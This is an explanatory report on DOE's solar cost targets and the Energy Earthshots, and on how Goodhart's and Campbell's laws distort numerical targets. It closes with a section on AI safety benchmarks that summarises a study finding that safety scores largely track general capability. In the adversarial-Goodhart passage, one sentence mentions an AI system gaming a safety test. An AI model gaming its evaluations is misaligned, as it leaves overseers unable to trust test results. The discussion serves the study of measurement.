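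As with the 6-cent target, Lazard's range is only a rough guide. A fair test would rerun the Kansas City calculation with 2025 costs and state which year's dollars it uses. DOE doesn't seem to have announced a result, though it announced its earlier success in 2017, more than three years before the deadline.

### What remains of the program

As late as 2024, the Department of Energy still listed 2, 4 and 5 cents as its 2030 targets. Since then, DOE has twice asked Congress for no solar research money at all:

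| Fiscal year | DOE's request for solar ($ million) | Final amount ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | 318 |
| 2025 | – | 42 |
| 2026 | 0 | 220 |
| 2027 | 0 | Not yet decided |

The 2024 figure is from the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), and the 2025 and 2026 amounts are from its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

The low figure for 2025 was DOE's decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration* explains that Congress had given written guidance on how to divide the money among the renewables office's programs, and that agencies had always followed such guidance. More than three-quarters of the way through the fiscal year, DOE released a plan that moved over $1 billion away from solar and other clean energy programs. McCormick (2026), in *A Brief Guide to FY2026 Appropriations*, describes the $220 million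 for 2026 as a 31% cut, which is correct relative to $318 million, but $220 million is also five times what solar got in 2025.

DOE gave different reasons for its two requests. For 2026 it argued that solar was mature enough to rely mostly on private money. This is an argument for the option to stop, and SunShot's success made it easier to make. The Federation of American Scientists objected that DOE was still funding coal, gas and nuclear power, which are more mature. For 2027 DOE rejected federal subsidies for "intermittent energy sources". That reason would apply however much solar still had to improve.

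The solar office has also lost its name. In January 2026 the Department of Energy's *CMEI Leadership* page still listed a solar office within the new Office of Critical Minerals and Energy Innovation. Later that month the department reorganized that office around three divisions. Its announcement, *Energy Department Announces Realignment of Critical Minerals and Energy Innovation Programs* (2026), mentions research on fuels, chemicals and hydropower but not solar. The 2027 budget request lists the solar budget as "Integrated Energy Systems (formerly Solar Energy Technologies)".

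DOE doesn't appear to have formally withdrawn the 2030 targets, but there is little sign they still guide its spending. The successor office lists no cost target among its research areas, and DOE's new fund for solar panels in space has no obvious connection to the 2030 targets. Solar research still has funding for 2026, so some work toward the targets may continue even if DOE no longer uses them.

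### Deciding in advance how a mission ends

A funder can settle several of these questions at the start, when nobody yet knows who will benefit from the answers.

The program should publish a result on the target's original due date, whether or not it has met the target, and even if it has since adopted a new one. Otherwise managers can replace a target they are about to miss with a more ambitious one for a later year, without having to report the miss.

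When one part of a program succeeds early, the funder should also decide what that means for the other parts. DOE could have left its rooftop targets at 8 and 10 cents until the industry reached them, and moved money from large plants to rooftop systems. If a program tightens a target, it should say whether the new number is based on what the country needs or on what engineers think they can achieve. DOE based its 2025 target mainly on need, so missing it wouldn't show that the research had been poor.

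A program may need to decide in advance when to replace the measure itself. A solar program could stop judging plants by cost alone once solar supplies, say, 10% of a region's electricity. It would then compare the cost with the price of electricity in the hours when solar plants run. In the small grid above, with 80 megawatts of solar and no batteries, a plant that produces power for 4 cents would exceed that price by a cent. Storage or cheaper panels could close that gap, and the program would get credit for either.

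"Mature" needs a definition too. A technology may be ready for private companies to build while some research on it still has no private funder. For example, a company that sells modules today gains little from proving that they will last 50 years. A program could agree to end its support for each line of research once companies have paid for most of that work for several years. That would give a later government a fairer test of maturity than whether solar plants are selling well.

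Finally, the funder should pay for measurement separately from research, and keep paying for some years after the research ends. DOE's 2026 request would have cut the budget of the National Laboratory of the Rockies, which produced the benchmarks, by 72%. None of these decisions can bind a later government, as DOE's handling of the 2025 money shows. But independent researchers with their own funding could still calculate in 2030 whether solar power had reached 2 cents, even if DOE had lost interest in the target.

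## The Energy Earthshots: the same method for other technologies

In June 2021, less than three months after tightening its solar targets, DOE began setting similar targets for other energy technologies. By October 2023 it had announced eight, called the Energy Earthshots. According to its progress report on the series, *Charting the Path* (2025), DOE modeled the approach partly on SunShot. It credits SunShot with cutting the cost of solar energy by 75% three years early, although this is true only of large plants.

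| Earthshot | Starting point | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | About $5 per kilogram | $1 per kilogram | 2031 |
| Long-duration storage | About 50 cents per kilowatt-hour (lithium-ion batteries, 2020) | 5 cents per kilowatt-hour | 2030 |
| Carbon removal | No reliable public figure | Less than $100 per net metric ton | 2031 |
| Enhanced geothermal | About $450 per megawatt-hour | $45 per megawatt-hour | 2035 |
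| Floating offshore wind | About $150 per megawatt-hour | $45 per megawatt-hour | 2035 |
| Industrial heat | Emissions from current heating methods | 85% lower emissions at a competitive cost | 2035 |
| Clean fuels and products | Emissions from petroleum products in 2019 | 85% lower emissions at a competitive cost | 2035 |
| Home energy | Current cost of upgrades and energy bills | Upgrades 50% cheaper, bills 20% lower | 2033 |

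For storage, geothermal and wind, DOE gives the target and a percentage cut, and the starting figures follow from those.

DOE fixed one of SunShot's weaknesses by giving the Earthshots a common dollar year. Hubert, Esposito and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hydrogen Shot* that every Earthshot will measure progress in 2020 dollars, so a program can't choose the year that makes its results look best. DOE has been less strict about floating wind. After inflation and supply problems raised costs, it kept the goal of a 70% cut but let the dollar target change. If the starting cost rose from $150 to $180, for example, the target would rise from $45 to $54.

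The industrial heat and clean fuels Earthshots set targets for emissions, and DOE doesn't specify what price would count as "competitive". A single price would mean little, because factories need heat at many temperatures and the American chemical industry makes more than 70,000 products. DOE instead tracks how many projects are in basic science, applied research and pilot plants. For clean fuels, it counts 445 investments worth over $4 billion. Both figures rise when DOE funds more projects, whether or not the research works.

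A per-gallon emissions target also doesn't account for how much fuel can be produced. Aviation fuel made from used cooking oil can cut emissions by 80%, close to the target, but there is only enough used oil to meet a small part of demand.

The home energy targets apply to households earning less than 80% of the local median income. DOE estimated that upgrades already make economic sense in 45% of these homes. Meeting the targets would raise that to 85%.

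### A dollar per kilogram of hydrogen

American companies make about 10 million metric tons of hydrogen a year, mainly for oil refineries and fertilizer plants. Nearly all of it comes from natural gas, at a cost that the consulting firm RBN Energy puts below $1.50 per kilogram. Making a ton of hydrogen this way releases about 10 tons of carbon dioxide.

An electrolyzer uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. If the electricity comes from wind, solar or nuclear power, the process causes almost no emissions, but in 2020 the hydrogen cost about $5 per kilogram. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Hydrogen Shot Strategy Discussion* (2022), officials described one way to get to a dollar, with a stop at $2 in 2026:

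| | 2020 ($5) | 2026 ($2) | 2031 ($1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity per kilogram (kilowatt-hours) | 55 | 51 | 46 |
| Price per kilowatt-hour | 5.1 cents | 2.5 cents | 1.2 cents |
| Electrolyzer system per kilowatt | $1,500 | $250 | $150 |
| Capacity factor | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Life of the stack (hours) | 60,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |

The stack is the part that splits the water. The rest of the system supplies it with power and water and collects the gas.

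These inputs give a rough breakdown of the cost. In 2020, each kilogram of hydrogen took 55 kilowatt-hours of electricity at 5.1 cents each, or $2.81. One kilowatt of electrolyzer at an 80% capacity factor used 7,008 kilowatt-hours a year, enough to produce 127 kilograms (7,008 / 55). With the recovery factor of 0.08 from the earlier solar example, the $1,500 of equipment cost $120 a year, or 94 cents per kilogram.

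| Dollars per kilogram | 2020 | 2026 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2.81 | 1.28 | 0.55 |
| Equipment | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Left for everything else | 1.25 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Total | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

"Everything else" includes replacement stacks, upkeep, installation and taxes. DOE's own model uses different finance terms, so its split would differ somewhat.

More than half of the $4 saving has to come from spending less on electricity. A lower price of power, which electrolyzer researchers can't bring about themselves, accounts for between $1.79 and $2.15 of the $4, depending on whether one counts the price drop before or after the improvement in efficiency.

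The price of electricity therefore sets a floor on the cost of hydrogen. If an electrolyzer uses 50 kilowatt-hours per kilogram and power costs 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone costs a dollar per kilogram. More efficient equipment can lower that floor, but producing a kilogram of hydrogen from water takes at least 39 kilowatt-hours of energy. High-temperature electrolyzers can take some of this energy as heat, but ordinary ones need it all as electricity, so they can't reach a dollar if power costs more than about 2.5 cents. EPRI's *Prospects for Large-Scale Production of Hydrogen by Water Electrolysis*, a study from the electricity industry's research institute, concludes that even hydrogen at $2 would require power at 2 cents or less.

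DOE's price of 1.2 cents per kilowatt-hour was an example for an electrolyzer connected directly to a wind farm. It is well below DOE's 2030 target of 2 cents for large solar plants. At 2 cents, the 2031 electrolyzer would use 92 cents of electricity per kilogram of hydrogen, leaving 8 cents of the $1 target for all other costs.

A wind farm also produces less than its full output most of the time, so the electrolyzer would often stand idle. At a 50% capacity factor, a system that still cost $1,500 per kilowatt would add $1.26 per kilogram, more than the whole target. Developers therefore need low-cost equipment to use the cheapest power.

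The U.S. Department of Energy accepts that many combinations of price, efficiency and lifetime could meet the cost goal. But it requires developers to meet all the targets in a combination on the same system, so a laboratory can't claim success with one cheap electrolyzer and another efficient one. SunShot's separate component targets lacked such a rule. The one-dollar goal excludes delivery and dispensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOE Hydrogen Program Appropriations* (2024), so a trucking company filling its tanks would pay more than a dollar.

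Costs have since risen. In December 2024, Hubert and colleagues put hydrogen made with grid electricity at about $6 to $8 per kilogram. They attributed the increase since 2021 to supply problems, higher installation costs and inflation. DOE's estimate for electrolyzers connected directly to clean power was still about $5. H2Tech's *Some US projects will meet $1/kg target by 2031* reports that in 2023 DOE forecast a cost of $1.50 to $2 by 2035. DOE thought some projects might meet the $1 target, but it evidently didn't expect a typical project to do so even by 2035, four years after the deadline.

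Complete plants remain expensive. The Australian Renewable Energy Agency's *Hydrogen Capital Cost Reduction Study* (2026) puts their 2025 cost at 4,770 to 7,250 Australian dollars per kilowatt, or about $3,100 to $4,700 at 65 American cents to the Australian dollar. These estimates probably cover more than DOE's 2026 figure of $250 per kilowatt for an electrolyzer system, so the gap is smaller than it looks. But a buyer has to pay for the whole plant, and with DOE's other assumptions for 2026, $3,100 per kilowatt adds $2.89 to the cost of each kilogram of hydrogen.

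Building larger plants doesn't seem to lower the cost per kilowatt much either. Australian engineers estimated that a 10,000-megawatt plant would cost only 9% less per kilowatt than a 1,000-megawatt plant of the same type, though the two sites differ.

Natural gas plants that capture their carbon dioxide come closer to the target price, at about $1.60 per kilogram in DOE's models. But they still typically cause more than 4 kilograms of emissions for each kilogram of hydrogen. DOE wanted further research to lower both the cost and the emissions.

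### Enhanced geothermal power

Ordinary geothermal plants need hot water that already flows underground. For an enhanced geothermal system, engineers drill into hot rock, open cracks in it with pressurized water, and pump water through the cracks from one well to another.

DOE took its target of $45 per megawatt-hour, or 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, from a model of the power system. NREL calculated that deep enhanced geothermal plants built by 2035 would generate electricity at an average cost of $45.60 per megawatt-hour in 2019 dollars. It assumed that drilling and other technology would improve, so the target is partly a forecast of what successful research would achieve.

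Dollars per watt would be a poor measure for geothermal power. A kilowatt of geothermal capacity that runs 90% of the time produces 7,884 kilowatt-hours a year, five times as much as a kilowatt of solar with an 18% capacity factor. At 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity is worth $355 a year. With the same recovery factor of 0.08, this would pay for about $4,400 of construction, before subtracting upkeep. A geothermal plant also runs after sunset, an advantage that the cost per kilowatt-hour doesn't measure.

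Jones's *Introduction to the Enhanced Geothermal Shot Technology Pathways* lists narrower goals, including a 60% cut in the cost of building wells and access to 50% more hot rock. Engineers can check progress on the cost goal after every well. At FORGE, DOE's test site in Utah, drilling speed at a depth of 6,000 feet rose from about 14 to 100 feet per hour. The crew used diamond-tipped bits and planning methods from the oil and gas industry. These speeds count only time spent cutting rock. Crews also have to change bits and line the well, so the total time falls by a smaller percentage.

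Fervo Energy, a Houston company, has had similar results at its commercial site in Utah. Its cost per horizontal well fell from $9.4 million to $4.8 million over the first four wells. A 60% cut from the first well would bring the cost to $3.8 million, though DOE may have used a different starting point. Fervo later drilled a 15,765-foot test well into 520°F rock in 16 days of drilling.

This is fast progress, and DOE thought in January 2025 that it might meet the geothermal target early. But its progress report doesn't give a current cost per megawatt-hour. Cheaper wells don't reduce the cost of the surface power plant, and the rock has to stay hot for decades. In August 2024 the FORGE team pumped water through the rock for 30 days, and it came back at a steady 370°F. That is encouraging, but a month is too short to establish how quickly the rock will cool. Part of the result in 2035 will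 have to be a forecast, as with the solar module meant to last 50 years.

### A hundred dollars per ton of carbon dioxide

The carbon removal target covers six approaches, including machines that filter carbon dioxide out of the air, planting forests, storing carbon in soil and using the ocean. Its unit is a net ton, so emissions caused by the work are subtracted from the amount removed. Suppose a machine captures 100 tons for $10,000, or $100 per ton. If producing its electricity releases 20 tons, the net removal is 80 tons and the cost is $125 per net ton. With dirtier electricity that releases 50 tons, the same machine's cost rises to $200 per net ton.

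For other approaches, even the first number is uncertain. A company can measure how much gas it pumps underground, but a forest owner has to estimate how much carbon the trees hold, how much would have grown anyway and how much will later burn. Suppose a project spends $50 for every ton it claims to remove. If it actually removes 90% of that amount, the cost is $56 per ton and the project meets the target. If it removes 40%, the cost is $125 per ton and the project fails. Two honest experts using different methods could disagree about whether DOE had succeeded.

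DOE acknowledges the problem, saying there is "no single standard to measure this value" and no reliable public starting cost. It requires storage for at least 100 years and counts the cost of verification toward the $100, but nobody can confirm a century of storage by 2031.

DOE also plans to judge progress by the "average cost" of a ton, but it hasn't said how it will weight the six approaches. If forests removed nine tons at $50 each and a machine removed one at $500, the average would be $95, and the program could report success while removal by machine still cost five times the $100 target. DOE currently estimates that air-capture machines cost about $300 to $700 per net ton.

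### Comparison with solar in 2011

| | Solar in 2011 | Hydrogen from electrolyzers | Enhanced geothermal | Carbon removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Factories made more than 10 gigawatts of modules a year | About 1 gigawatt installed worldwide in 2023 | A few sites, but an established drilling industry | Mostly experiments and pilots |
| Buyers | Utilities and households, often with subsidies | Refineries and fertilizer plants, with a cheaper supply from gas | Utilities | Governments and volunteers |
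| Unit | Watt and kilowatt-hour | Kilogram, with a limit on emissions | Megawatt-hour | Net ton, without one standard |

When DOE set its solar target, it knew that German subsidies and Chinese factories were already expanding the industry. Electrolyzer makers had no comparable market in 2021. DOE reports that American electrolyzer capacity rose from 0.17 gigawatts in 2021 to 4.5 in 2024, but this includes planned projects. Refineries that already use hydrogen have little reason to pay $5 per kilogram for hydrogen from electrolyzers when they can get it from other sources for $1.50. A federal tax credit of up to $3 per kilogram, for plants that start construction by the deadline, narrows the price gap without improving the technology.

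Geothermal developers don't have this problem, because they sell ordinary electricity. They don't have factories turning out identical products, but they can hire oil crews and rent their rigs, and a crew can apply what it learned on one well to the next a few weeks later. Solar installers also work one site at a time, but a geothermal developer drills many deep wells in the same rock and keeps the savings.

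Carbon removal did worst on the questions a funder should ask before choosing a numerical target. Someone has to be willing to pay for the removal, but most individual buyers get nothing they can use or resell. DOE set up a prize to buy carbon removal itself, which creates some demand, but that demand depends on the next budget.

DOE took care not to tie all the research to these deadlines. In 2023 it selected 11 national laboratory centers and 18 university projects to study the basic science behind the Earthshots, with $264 million planned over up to four years. Sunita Satyapal, who led the hydrogen office, told the American Institute of Physics that the same scientists often received both basic research money and applied grants. DOE could then set performance targets for some of their work and not for the rest.

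### Technical results and political decisions

DOE published the January 2025 progress report just as the Biden administration was leaving office, so the results up to then can't be due to the next administration's decisions. Clean hydrogen was already far behind, although Congress had given DOE billions of dollars for it. Floating wind had become more expensive. Geothermal drilling had improved greatly, while the emissions and carbon removal programs were still working out how to measure progress.

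Long-duration storage was also behind, though DOE called its progress steady. Costs for several kinds of battery had fallen by 10% to 30% between 2021 and 2024. Even a 30% cut over three years is only 11% a year, and a 90% cut over ten years requires about 21% a year. If a battery type was 30% cheaper in 2024 than at the 2020 starting point, its cost would still need to fall by 28% a year to reach the 90% cut by 2030. DOE's researchers thought the best combinations of innovations could bring storage costs to between 3 and 26 cents per kilowatt-hour, depending on the technology, so some types might reach 5 cents and others almost certainly wouldn't.

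Political decisions then changed the conditions for several of the targets. President Trump suspended new offshore wind leasing on his first day back in office in January 2025. That October, DOE canceled its awards to the California and Pacific Northwest hydrogen hubs, two of the seven regional networks it had chosen in 2023. The department has also reorganized the offices that ran much of the work. If floating wind misses its 2035 target, the lack of American projects will be part of the reason, so the miss alone won't show whether the engineering could have succeeded. Hydrogen is easier to judge because its costs had risen before the cancellations.

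In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Earthshots* page still listed the numerical goals for hydrogen, storage, carbon removal, geothermal, wind, heat and fuels, but the hydrogen goal no longer included the word "clean". Hydrogen from natural gas already costs less than $1.50 per kilogram, so reaching $1 now requires a cut of about a third, although the page still gives the reduction as 80%. A company could meet the new goal by using cheaper natural gas, without an electrolyzer.

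DOE also changed the industrial heat goal, removing the word "decarbonization" but keeping the requirement for 85% lower emissions, so that target is as hard to meet as before. The hydrogen goal, by contrast, had limited emissions only through a single adjective.

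## How a numerical target can distort a research mission

The revised hydrogen target is weak because it is missing one word. Even a carefully worded target can go wrong, because people behave differently once they are trying to hit it. Two well-known laws describe this problem, one from central banking and one from the evaluation of social programs.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s, central banks began trying to control inflation by controlling the amount of money in the economy. There are several ways to measure that amount, and each country tended to target the measure that had tracked national income most closely. By 1975 many of these measures had stopped tracking income closely, and the problem seemed worst for the ones that countries had targeted.

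The British economist Charles Goodhart commented on this at a conference in Sydney that year, in a paper he later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). He said that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line", according to the first-person account in *Goodhart's law* (2018). The best-known version is Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her claim is stronger, because Goodhart described only a tendency.

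The American psychologist Donald Campbell had presented a similar law in 1974. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he wrote that the more people use a number to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

Campbell gives the example of Soviet factories. Planners had found the total weight of a factory's products a useful summary of its output. But when weight became the official goal, nail factories made only their largest nails, and when the goal was the number of items, they made only the smallest.

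*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In its model, a regulator has a goal but can observe only a metric, and accepts only outcomes that score above some threshold on it. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing for the metric causes its statistical relationship to the goal to collapse. In SunShot's case, DOE was the regulator, cheap solar electricity was the goal, and dollars per watt was one of the metrics.

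### Regressional: choosing projects by noisy forecasts

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the metric equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for a high score also selects for large errors that raise the score.

Suppose grant applicants forecast how many cents per watt their projects will save. The true savings average 10 cents, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5 cents. The forecasts are honest but contain errors, and both savings and errors follow a bell curve. The manager should then expect:

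expected saving = 10 + (forecast − 10) × 5² / (5² + error²)

Here "error" is the standard deviation of the forecasting errors. If it is 5 cents, a project with a forecast of 30 cents will save about 20 cents on average. The manager can still use the forecasts to pick the best projects, but the winners' forecasts will add up to more than those projects actually save.

If some forecasts are less reliable than others, the ranking can change too. Say a team working on a new material forecasts 30 cents, with an error of 10, and a team improving silicon modules forecasts 18 cents, with an error of 2. The formula gives 14 cents for the new material and 17 for silicon. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional variant as the easiest to beat because it can be corrected in this way. But the correction favors familiar technologies, whose costs are easier to forecast.

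The formula also fails if a few forecasts are wildly wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that errors that follow a bell curve do little harm. But if extreme errors are much more common than extreme successes, the relationship can reverse, so that among the highest forecasts, a higher one tends to mean a smaller real saving.

This distortion is possible in any grant competition, including SunShot's. Someone would have to compare the winners' forecasts with their results to find out whether it occurred there. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that random error doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The objection is fair, and Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say their categories don't match the original discussions. But it concerns what to call the effect, and a funder will still lose money on bad forecasts.

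### Extremal: cheap watts that wear out sooner

In the extremal variant, selecting for the metric leads to conditions where it no longer tracks the goal as it used to. A manufacturer might first make modules cheaper by wasting less silicon, which doesn't shorten their life, so cheaper watts mean cheaper electricity. When those savings run out, the manufacturer may switch to a thinner seal that lets in moisture. The modules could then fail sooner, and electricity might not get cheaper even though each watt does.

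Suppose design A costs $1.00 per watt and lasts 15 years, while design B costs $1.15 per watt and lasts 30. A manager with a target of $1 per watt would choose A. The table compares the cost of electricity from each design, assuming a discount rate (the interest rate in the LCOE formula) of 7% and a capacity factor of 18%.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Installed cost per kilowatt | $1,000 | $1,150 |
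| Life | 15 years | 30 years |
| Capital recovery factor | 0.1098 | 0.0806 |
| Yearly capital cost | $109.80 | $92.70 |
| Yearly operating cost | $10 | $10 |
| Yearly output (kilowatt-hours) | 1,577 | 1,577 |
| LCOE (cents per kilowatt-hour) | 7.6 | 6.5 |

Design B costs 15% more per watt than design A, but its electricity costs 14% less. The owner has to build A twice to get 30 years of power. At a 7% discount rate, a second dollar spent in 15 years is worth 36 cents today ($1 / 1.07^15), so A really costs $1.36 per watt.

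Which design is cheaper depends on the discount rate. At about 13.5% they cost the same, and at 15% A is slightly cheaper, at 11.5 cents per kilowatt-hour against 11.7. Even at 7%, A is the better choice if the price of a new plant falls by more than 59%, to below 41 cents per watt, by the time A wears out after 15 years. The modeled price of a large plant fell by more than that between 2010 and 2017. When prices are falling quickly, LCOE overstates the disadvantage of a short life.

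Some technologies in the Department of Energy's 2010 white paper resemble design A. DOE considered organic cells a promising path to very inexpensive modules, but getting them to last more than five years was still a problem. At a 7% discount rate, a five-year module would have to cost about 17 cents per watt to match a 30-year module at 50 cents, even if installing the replacements were free.

Many solar inverters contained electrolytic capacitors, which failed about ten times as often as thin-film ones. If an inverter costs 10 cents per watt and the owner replaces it at the same price after 15 years, the total cost in present value is 13.6 cents. An inverter that cost 12 cents and lasted 30 years would be a better buy, but it would miss DOE's 10-cent component target. Manufacturers were making short-lived inverters before SunShot, so the target didn't cause the problem, but making inverters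 last longer didn't count toward meeting it.

SunShot's results can't show whether pressure to cut costs has made modules less durable, because the benchmark behind the 2017 announcement assumed that plants would last 30 years. For modules, this distortion is therefore possible but not established.

### Causal: changing the finance assumptions

In the causal variant, the regulator's action breaks the link between the metric and the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner uses measured wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, but building many windmills changes the wind. Value deflation is similar, since each new solar plant lowers the midday price that all solar plants earn.

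One form of the causal variant is "metric manipulation", in which the regulator changes only the metric. For example, a teacher can raise a student's grade without teaching the student anything. An energy department could similarly lower the calculated cost of electricity by entering a lower interest rate in the LCOE formula, which benefits nobody if actual rates haven't changed. If owners can actually borrow at a lower rate, their electricity does cost less, but not because of research.

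The finance assumptions for SunShot changed between 2010 and 2017, and under the 2010 assumptions, the 2017 benchmark plant would have missed the 6-cent target. Someone may have chosen the new assumptions to meet the target, but DOE's published assumptions don't show this, and financing may well have become cheaper by 2017.

A program can also look better by making its starting point look worse. Campbell mentions rumors that some schools gave the first test in a way that kept scores low, so that the second would show a larger gain. The laboratory that produced DOE's benchmarks later raised its estimate of the 2010 cost of home solar. It may have had good technical reasons, but the revision made the program's progress look greater.

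*Goodhart's law* points out that authorities often feel pressure to show that they have met the targets they set. DOE set the solar target, owned the laboratory that calculated the result, and announced the success.

### Adversarial: gaming by grant applicants

In the adversarial variant, someone whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the breakdown. When the regulator's own rewards prompt the behavior, Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them for the money. An AI system that games a safety test would be another adversarial case.

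Grant applicants have a motive to exaggerate. If DOE ranks proposals by promised savings, applicants can improve their chances by assuming cheap materials and a factory that always runs at full capacity. These errors all make projects look better, so they don't cancel out over many projects as random errors partly do. The formula for random errors won't correct for this bias unless the manager also knows how much applicants typically exaggerate.

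Program managers can also game a measure by choosing easy cases. Campbell describes an employment office that rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs. The staff focused on the people who were easiest to place and neglected those who needed the most help. DOE judged its Incubator partly by how much private money the companies in it raised, so a manager could have raised that figure by picking companies that investors already liked.

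Both kinds of gaming are possible but unproven for SunShot. Researchers have observed similar behavior in Texarkana, where a school program paid private contractors according to how much their students' test scores rose. The contractors taught the students answers to questions on the final test and argued that raising those scores was the agreed goal.

Ed Crooks, who writes about energy, thinks Goodhart's law applies to energy efficiency standards as well, including American fuel-economy rules. Larger vehicles face looser standards, so a carmaker can comply by making a car bigger instead of more efficient.

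### Technological lock-in

A target can also narrow a program without anyone gaming it. Lock-in occurs when an established technology stays ahead because it is already established. Its sales pay for bigger factories, which lower its price and bring in more sales. A new technology that might eventually be cheaper never sells enough to catch up.

A near deadline makes this more likely. Suppose that in 2010 a silicon module costs $1 per watt and gets 5% cheaper each year, while a module made from a new material costs $4 per watt and gets 20% cheaper each year. In 2017 silicon is still cheaper, at 70 cents against 84. By 2020 the new material costs 43 cents and silicon 60. A manager with the white paper's 2017 deadline would fund silicon, and one with the later 2020 deadline would fund the new material. But the new material will only get cheaper if someone keeps funding its development.

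VX News asked Minh Le, the former SunShot director, about this risk. Le called lock-in "a significant challenge" and said government and industry should invest in potentially transformative technologies. But he said most of the more than 40 gigawatts of solar in the United States had come from "incremental, but solid, innovation". He said solar's real competition was power plants that emit carbon dioxide, not other kinds of solar cell.

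Le's reply is convincing for the 2020 target, because silicon modules became far cheaper than DOE staff had thought possible. If DOE had spent all its money on replacing silicon, it would not have funded the technology that met the goal. His reply is weaker as a guide to later targets, because silicon's success doesn't show what another material would have achieved with the same investment.

SunShot probably did little to lock in silicon, since Asian manufacturers would have built their enormous factories whatever DOE funded. DOE also reserved some money for the longer term. Next Generation PV received about 15% of the solar awards that DOE announced in September 2011, which was a reasonable amount to spend in case the forecast was wrong.

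### Safeguards and what they cost

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes some forms of the problem as unavoidable. A funder can reduce the damage, but each safeguard has drawbacks.

**Side conditions** rule out bad ways of meeting a target. DOE's white paper had several, covering abundant materials, recycling and safety. It also required modules to last at least 30 years, which would have excluded design A.

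SunShot applied these conditions loosely. DOE had warned that the future of CIGS modules depended on supplies of indium and gallium, and had pointed to a similar material made with zinc and tin. In 2011 it funded a CIGS manufacturing consortium anyway. The benchmark behind the 2017 announcement was a cost calculation, so it couldn't show whether the modules were recyclable.

Strict conditions can exclude useful technologies. DOE listed the supply of materials as a barrier for cadmium telluride, which became the main American success in thin films. A firm rule requiring abundant materials might have cut off support for it. A funder also has to define each condition and pay someone to check it.

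Pairing two measures makes it harder to improve one at the expense of the other. SunShot did this by setting targets in both dollars per watt and cents per kilowatt-hour. Design A meets the first target but misses the second, at 7.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. But a program with two targets can announce whichever result looks better, unless it has promised to meet both targets with the same plant.

Campbell expected several imperfect measures to work better than one, but noted that another researcher, V. Ridgeway, doubted it. A Soviet nail factory with targets for both weight and number couldn't have met both by making only the largest or only the smallest nails, but it could still have made a single medium size and ignored customers who needed any other.

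**Independent measurement** helps against manipulation and exaggerated claims. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator discovered what the contractors were doing. SunShot had this safeguard only in part. Different laboratories modeled the benchmark and collected prices from real plants, but both belonged to DOE. Outside measurement costs money, and recorded prices arrive later than modeled ones.

A funder that revises its targets periodically can replace a measure that no longer tracks the goal. DOE revised its solar targets several times. But frequent changes make it harder for companies to plan, and they let managers drop a target they are about to miss.

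Lower stakes reduce the temptation to cheat. Campbell trusted Chicago's census figures more than its vote counts, even though officials guarded the votes far more carefully. Jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while politicians had until recently hardly used the census to make decisions. He advised evaluators to judge programs rather than the people who run them, partly because administrators whose careers are at risk can sabotage an evaluation.

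A research office could follow this advice by using dollars per watt to find expensive parts of a plant, without tying anyone's promotion to the number. But it would lose some of the pressure that makes a target useful. SunShot doesn't seem to have adopted this safeguard deliberately, and a public deadline with the Energy Secretary's name attached raised the stakes for the whole office.

Campbell also wanted advocates to justify a program by the seriousness of the problem rather than their certainty about one solution, and to say in advance that they would try another if the first failed. Shaver and Staines replied that a leader who sounds tentative will get only a half-hearted effort. DOE was closer to their view when it promised solar power at a dollar per watt by a fixed date, though it left open which technology would reach that price.

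## Numerical targets for AI safety based on test results

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of their work deals with misuse, such as a person asking a system for help with a cyberattack. The rest deals mainly with alignment, which means making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. Most of this work concerns large language models, which companies train on enormous amounts of text and increasingly use as agents that write code and browse the web with little supervision.

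Safety researchers have no agreed unit like solar's price per watt. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), a research agenda from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, lists how to quantify misalignment as an open question, along with how to build tests that stay valid once developers optimize for them. The funder wants tests that measure the intended property and predict how a system will behave in real use.

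Researchers do have many test results, and some of them could be written as targets in SunShot's form.

### Whether safety tests measure safety

In their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues checked whether popular safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) measured anything other than general ability. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. They combined these into one ability score per model using principal component analysis, which chooses the weights that capture as much as possible of the difference between models. Then they ranked the models by ability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is identical and −1 if it is reversed.

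Scores on several safety benchmarks mostly tracked models' general ability. The correlation with ability was about 0.8 for both TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgment. It was about −0.5 for MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful behavior in text-based games, so more capable models tended to do worse. It was close to −0.9 for a test of knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, because models that know less count as safer on that test.

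A program with a TruthfulQA target could therefore have met it by waiting for the next model. DOE had a similar problem with solar prices, which it expected to fall by 37% without SunShot, but it at least published that forecast.

A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with general capability. If more capable models really do repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off, whatever the cause. The correlation also depends on which models are in the sample, and the companies that build the most capable models may also spend the most on safety. The finding is mainly a reason to be careful about crediting safety work for higher scores.

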